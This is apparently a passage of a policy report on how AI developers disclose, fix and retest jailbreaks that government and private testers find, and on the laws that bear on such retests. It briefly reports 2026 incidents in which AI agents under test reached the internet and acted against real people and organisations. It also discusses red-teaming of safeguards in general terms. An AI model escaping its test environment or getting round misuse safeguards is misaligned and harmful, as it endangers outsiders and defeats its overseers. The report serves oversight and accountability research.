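The lack of contradictions is only somewhat reassuring, because readers can find them only by comparing two accounts of the same test. UK AISI's post on GPT-5.5 is the only detailed account from testers, and its wording is very close to OpenAI's.

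### Whether the institute's silence confirms the text

A lack of objection from UK AISI would confirm OpenAI's account of the institute's work only if the institute had read the passage in time, could recognise any mistakes, and was both free and willing to object in public.

UK AISI probably reads at least some drafts of developers' documents. The matching accounts of GPT-5.5 suggest coordination, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have announced in July 2026 what UK AISI "expects" without asking it. The institute's September 2025 post also came out on the same day as the companies' posts. But none of this shows that the institute has a right to review drafts, and it didn't mention one in that post. It may have seen only the paragraph about its own tests, in which case it couldn't have commented on an introduction that left out the results.

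Developers' review of testers' reports is better documented than testers' review of developers' documents. OpenAI checks what its contractors write before they publish. Outside researchers who examined a Google DeepMind safety case disclosed in *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* that they had let the company comment on a draft, so readers can take its involvement into account. A developer could likewise add a sentence on whether the tester had seen the passage about its findings and agreed with it.

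UK AISI would easily notice if a developer's document misdescribed its work, for example by giving the wrong number of hours or describing a jailbreak as narrower than it was. But it can't confirm that a fix works if it hasn't tested it. When OpenAI wrote that it had worked to mitigate the institute's jailbreaks, the institute may have known only what OpenAI told it about that work.

UK AISI can, at least sometimes, publish an unfavourable result about a named product, as it did in the GPT-5.5 post that Digital Watch summarised. It isn't publicly known whether the institute needed OpenAI's consent. Its trends report doesn't name the products, which may have been the institute's own choice or a condition of its access. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so readers can infer almost nothing when it doesn't comment on a system card.

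The most doubtful part of the argument is that the AI Security Institute would be willing to object. The testing is voluntary, and the institute described the access it received from OpenAI and Anthropic as "necessary to carry out this work". If it publicly disputed the wording of one card, it could lose the chance to test the next model, and most people at the institute would presumably think that wasn't worth the risk. There is some evidence against this worry, because OpenAI gave the institute extensive access to GPT-5.6 after it published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. But the institute's post agreed with OpenAI's card, so this doesn't show how a company would react to a real dispute.

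The institute's silence is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI didn't seriously misstate the testers' findings. It is weak evidence that the fixes worked, and almost no evidence that OpenAI included everything important. The institute could accept every sentence of OpenAI's account as true and still think it too favourable overall.

### Reasons for saying little

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of an attack secret, because some people would use a working universal jailbreak to do harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks and design explosives. Meta says it doesn't describe all its safeguards because doing so would weaken them. Google DeepMind withholds details of the attack scenarios it used to evaluate Deep Think for similar reasons.

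Normal practice in software security also supports some delay. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and gives the vendor time to repair it before anyone publishes. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled software flaws since 1988 by arranging a limited period of secrecy followed by a public notice. That precedent supports keeping findings secret for months but not permanently. The main difference is that a software patch often removes the flaw completely, while variants of a jailbreak may still work, so developers can reasonably ask to keep the method secret for longer.

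Confidentiality can protect the testers as well as the developer. A small firm may not want its name in a document about biological weapons, and a security company may consider its methods trade secrets. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and a detailed list of what government institutes tested could reveal which weapons or techniques worry their governments most.

The critics mostly accept these reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and complete prompts, and the disclosures they ask for would not tell an attacker what to type. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected companies. They also want the public to see how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they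 are and how long the fixes take.

The critics' best argument is that developers have already published most of this information in one document or another. OpenAI has named UK AISI, described its access, given the six hours, stated how widely a jailbreak worked and relayed the institute's forecast that more would follow. It evidently thought this was safe, so security concerns in general can't explain why so many other documents omit the same kinds of facts, though a particular case may have special circumstances. The notable exception is a successful retest by the original finder, which no developer in the table has clearly reported, although reporting one would be no more dangerous than saying that a flaw was patched.

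A better objection to publishing such figures is that hours and counts are easy to misuse. A developer that gives testers more access will probably see its safeguards broken sooner, and a newspaper might rank it below a rival that gave them almost none. If that happened often, developers would have a reason to restrict access. Reporting the level of access alongside the hours would reduce the problem, but headline writers would often leave it out. Another objection is that an attacker might choose a target by how quickly testers had broken it, although a determined attacker could learn much the same by trying.

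In a joint post, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI welcomed programmes that invite the public to report jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies warned that sorting through the reports could take considerable work. Their list of questions that still needed research included how to judge severity and how public such programmes should be. So UK AISI's staff have supported more reporting to developers without taking a position on how much the public should learn.

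Developers also have reasons for silence that they are less likely to give. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They also cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of known risks could help people who later sue a company for negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that at least one developer takes the legal risk seriously, but it doesn't show that lawyers removed anything from a system card. If fear of lawsuits does keep findings out of these documents, voluntary promises of openness are unlikely to get the most damaging ones published.

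## What "patched" establishes and who can confirm it

A developer that says it has patched a jailbreak may be making any of four claims. Each needs different evidence, and a fix can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

| What "patched" might mean | Evidence that would show it | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| The exact attack fails | Many repeats of the reported attack on the repaired system | A statement that it fails, occasionally with a rate |
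| Close variants fail | New variations on the attack, preferably from someone who didn't work on the fix | Very little about any particular fix |
| The whole class of weakness is closed | A reason in the design why such attacks can't work, plus long and unsuccessful searches by new testers | An aim, or a description of a new design |
| The fix works in the product people use | A test of the released version through an ordinary account, with a record of the version and settings | Almost nothing from outside the company |

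Even showing that the exact attack fails takes more than one attempt, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If a tester repeats the attack 20 times after the fix and it fails every time, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 14%, assuming the attempts are independent. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

Anthropic did publish a block rate of over 99% for Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. If 1% of attempts still got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic banned the account first.

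Developers' documents support this narrow claim better than the others, since a developer that has the tester's report can rerun the attack at any time, as OpenAI did in its regression tests on GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders still have to rely on the developer's account of the result.

It is harder to confirm that a fix also stops variants of a jailbreak. A developer often fixes a jailbreak by training a classifier on examples of it, and nobody knows in advance how much an attack can differ from those examples before the classifier misses it. The original finder is usually the best person to check, because they know which parts of the attack mattered. The best published evidence is Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which training on variations of older attacks stopped most of the later ones. That supports Anthropic's method in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's fix worked for any particular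 jailbreak that a government found. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that UK AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks like those already reported, so it is reasonable to assume that variants still worked.

Failed attacks, however many, cannot prove a developer's claim that it has closed a whole class of weakness, though a single successful attack can disprove it. The developer can also defend the claim against a new jailbreak by saying that the jailbreak belongs to a different class. To make the claim testable, the developer would have to define the class beforehand, at least to the testers. Anthropic restructured its classifiers to address a class of weakness, but it published the aim without a test of whether the change achieved it.

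A fix can also work on the developer's test system and be missing from the product. UK AISI couldn't rule this out for GPT-5.5, because a configuration problem kept it from verifying the final safeguards. Sometimes the product is better protected than the version the institute tested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's most difficult simulated cyberattack in just over five hours, with the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks turned off. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI is probably right, but the public has a government test of the model's abilities and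 only the company's own word on how well the safeguards restrain it.

Better records would make fixes easier to confirm. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for organisations that buy AI tests, argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" like the record software teams keep of each change to a live system: which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what changed. The commentary focuses on faulty test environments, such as the one at the security company Irregular that let models reach the internet. It argues that a buyer should be able to ask, months later, whether its own test ran in the faulty environment. A developer could keep a similar record for fixes. If it logged which version of a classifier had stopped a reported jailbreak, a tester or auditor could check whether that version was still running.

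### How a fix can lapse

A fix that works at launch can stop working later without anyone deciding to remove it. The risk depends partly on where the developer made the fix. If the developer trained the model to refuse the attack, the fix is in that model's weights, and a successor may need the same training. A classifier can carry over to the next model, but it was trained on the old model's answers, and a more capable model may give harmful help in forms absent from its training data. A probe that reads signals inside the model needs rebuilding for each new model because the signals differ.

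Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. Someone who confirmed a fix in August would have had to recheck it several times by the end of September to know that it still held.

A developer can also change how suspicious an exchange must look before a classifier blocks it, and customers complain when it blocks harmless work. The repair of Fable 5 blocked some harmless work, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to relax the classifier later. By September, Anthropic's newer models allowed some work on vulnerabilities in source code, possibly including part of what the company had blocked in June. A tester who retried Amazon's technique might see it succeed and report that the patch had failed, even if Anthropic had chosen to allow that work. Testers therefore need to record both what the model did and what the developer's policy allowed at the time.

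Developers offer the same model through their websites, APIs, coding tools, agents and special programmes for approved users. In 2025 UK AISI found configurations of OpenAI's products in which harmful content could pass without moderation. A tester who confirms a fix on the website has therefore learned little about the API, where different checks may apply.

Customers who can retrain a model may undo a safeguard. The AI Security Institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, summarises an October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. Developers of such models can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute found this effective, but the protection did not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on their own data.

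The simplest protection against lapses is to run the same tests after every change. Developers can do this privately with their collections of old jailbreaks, and governments have begun to acquire tests they could use the same way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American testing center, formerly CAISI. The questions could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

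Scale keeps the DualChem questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, which means the test can be reused. If a new version answered many more of the dangerous questions than the last one, the center would have reason to think a safeguard had weakened. But DualChem consists of plain questions, not jailbreaks, so a model's score could stay the same even if a patch had stopped working.

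### Estimating the jailbreaks that nobody found

A system may still have many unreported jailbreaks after its developer has fixed every reported one. If two teams have tested the same system, the number can be estimated with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see what proportion is marked.

Here is an invented example. Two teams independently test the same safeguards. Team A finds 10 jailbreaks, Team B finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found 4 of Team A's 10, or 40%. If Team B was just as good at finding the jailbreaks that Team A missed, its 8 are about 40% of all the jailbreaks there are, which gives a total of about 20:

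10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

Between them, the teams found 14 different jailbreaks (10 + 8 − 4), which leaves about 6 unfound. The developer could fix all 14 and truthfully report that it had mitigated every finding, even though the other 6 might still work.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The teams worked independently and didn't share notes.
- All the jailbreaks were about equally easy to find.
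- The system stayed the same throughout both tests.
- Someone could tell reliably whether two reports described the same jailbreak.
- Both teams reported everything they found.

Real tests would often violate the second assumption. If some jailbreaks are easy to find, both teams will tend to find them, so the overlap will be large and the formula will underestimate the total. It would overestimate the total if the teams had very different specialities, because they would rarely find the same attack even if few existed. An underestimate seems more likely with professional red teams, which read much of the same research, so the 6 would probably be too low.

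The small numbers are also a problem, because one disputed match can change the estimate a great deal. If the teams had found 3 jailbreaks in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be about 27, with 12 unfound. If they had found 5 in common, it would be 16, with 3 unfound. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. FAR.AI estimated that its library could generate more than 100 million different attacks, so counting every combination separately would make the total meaningless. The lists should consist of underlying weaknesses instead.

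Despite these problems, a rough figure would be more useful than "all findings were mitigated". OpenAI was well placed to produce one for GPT-5.6, because four private organisations began testing on the same day with the same kind of access. It would have had to compare their findings before it started fixing anything. If a developer fixes everything Team A reports before Team B begins, the two teams' findings no longer overlap and the formula stops working. The GPT-5 exercise with 19 biologists would not have suited the formula either, because the biologists shared their findings in a chat channel.

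Outsiders can't make the estimate themselves because it requires both teams' totals and the overlap between them. OpenAI didn't publish these numbers for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic didn't publish them for the tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

### The interruptions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several outside testers had to stop some of their work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and discovered that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Staff stopped all related evaluations within about an hour of the alert, and also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

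The AI Security Institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, set up monitoring of tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of this work and could resume "most evaluation activity" that week. The pause therefore lasted about two months for most evaluations and longer for the rest.

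Anthropic's pause was shorter. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and blamed a third party's misconfigured environment. It suspended external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August, according to Reuters. Irregular, whose environment was also at fault in a test of OpenAI's models, paused the affected evaluations. OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review how it arranges outside tests, including how it decides on requests to lower a model's safeguards.

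#### Whether the pauses stopped safeguard tests

None of these organisations said whether it had stopped testing safeguards against misuse. The tests that went wrong at UK AISI measured what models could do with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Jailbreak tests require the classifiers to be on, and many need no internet access beyond the connection to the model. A pause in the riskiest capability tests could therefore have left most safeguard testing unaffected.

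The pause probably delayed tests of cyber safeguards somewhat and tests of biological safeguards little or not at all, though this is an inference from how the tests work. When the institute disabled internal access to its most capable models, it must have interrupted any safeguard tests that relied on that access, and it didn't say how long this lasted. The most informative tests of cyber safeguards check whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long cyber task with software tools, and these tests resemble the paused evaluations. Anthropic's phrase "external cybersecurity evaluations" could also include attempts to break its cyber classifiers.

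UK AISI kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. The tests probably took place during the pause. In the letter, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he doesn't say whether they covered Astra's safeguards.

#### Releases without British testing

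Developers also withheld some of that month's other model releases from the institute, or reportedly did so, for reasons unrelated to the July incidents.

| Model | Release in September 2026 | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly no |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly no |

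Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. By contrast, the institute had received Mythos Preview for safety testing in April, the only government body outside the United States to do so, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. ITPro cited Politico's sources as saying that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models of 22 September. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article.

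The institute could still have tested Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models after release with an ordinary account, as FAR.AI does, but without the classifier labels and other inside information that had helped it break earlier safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, it would have needed access as an approved partner. Either way, it couldn't have told the developer before launch that an old jailbreak worked again.

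American government testers may have checked these models, and if Politico's sources were right, the White House had reserved the first look at the September models for them. But in June, White House officials had told CAISI, the main American testing center, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing internally.

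British access had recovered at least partly by 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, partly "to test robust safeguards". He didn't name the others. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A tester that may lose access to the next model can't promise to keep checking whether the flaws it found stay fixed.

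### Whether any rule would make someone retest a fix

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests of safeguards. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess them and to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaking. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. The office can then compare those reports with the developer's summary, which the public usually can't do.

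But the code requires an outside evaluation of the model before release, not a retest of a particular fix. It also lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception for similar models is sensible, since fully evaluating every small update would be wasteful, but a fix can easily stop working after a small update without anyone noticing.

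California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could meet these duties by explaining that it makes little use of outsiders. It may also leave out details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

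SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could discourage a company from writing "patched" when it knows the reported attack still works, but it does less to prevent ambiguity. If "patched" is true of the exact attack that was reported, a prosecutor would have to show that readers reasonably took it to mean more, and that the difference mattered. The law may encourage vaguer wording, because "has worked to mitigate" is harder to disprove than "a government tester confirmed that the attack fails". A developer that never commissions a retest also has less evidence that could contradict its statement.

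New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state. Publishing a plan doesn't oblige anyone to retest a fix unless the plan promises a retest. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor could ask to see the report of a jailbreak, the record of the fix and the results of any later test, which a reader of a system card can't do. But an auditor whose task is only to check that a company followed its own procedures wouldn't object to the lack of an outside retest if those procedures never called for one.

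The voluntary schemes are no more specific about fixes. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House finalised in August covers the hacking capabilities of advanced models. Testing those capabilities doesn't show whether a fix for a jailbreak continues to work.

The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed in November that independent experts be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and said UK AISI would publish details of new international standards. According to Inc. Russia, the institute wrote to the prime minister that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The standards it planned to draft would be voluntary and cover monitoring, the transparency of automated research, and risk management.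 Retests could fit under risk management if the institute chose to include them.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These arrangements could do more to confirm fixes than any of these laws. An embedded evaluator could retry a jailbreak on the day the fix goes live, check which version of the classifier is running, and repeat the test after the next update. That would overcome most of the practical obstacles to retesting. But the evaluators would need permission to examine misuse safeguards as well as the models' own behaviour, and to publish at least whether a fix had held. Without that permission, the public would still have to rely on the developer's own account.

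The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, which would publish repair times, would address the problem from outside the developers. Parts of it already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaws in ordinary software. FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to respond.

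Someone would also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed. If the developer decides, the published times will show only how quickly companies declare jailbreaks fixed. If a case stays open until the original finder has retried the attack and some variants on the public product without success, developers will have a reason to arrange the retest themselves.
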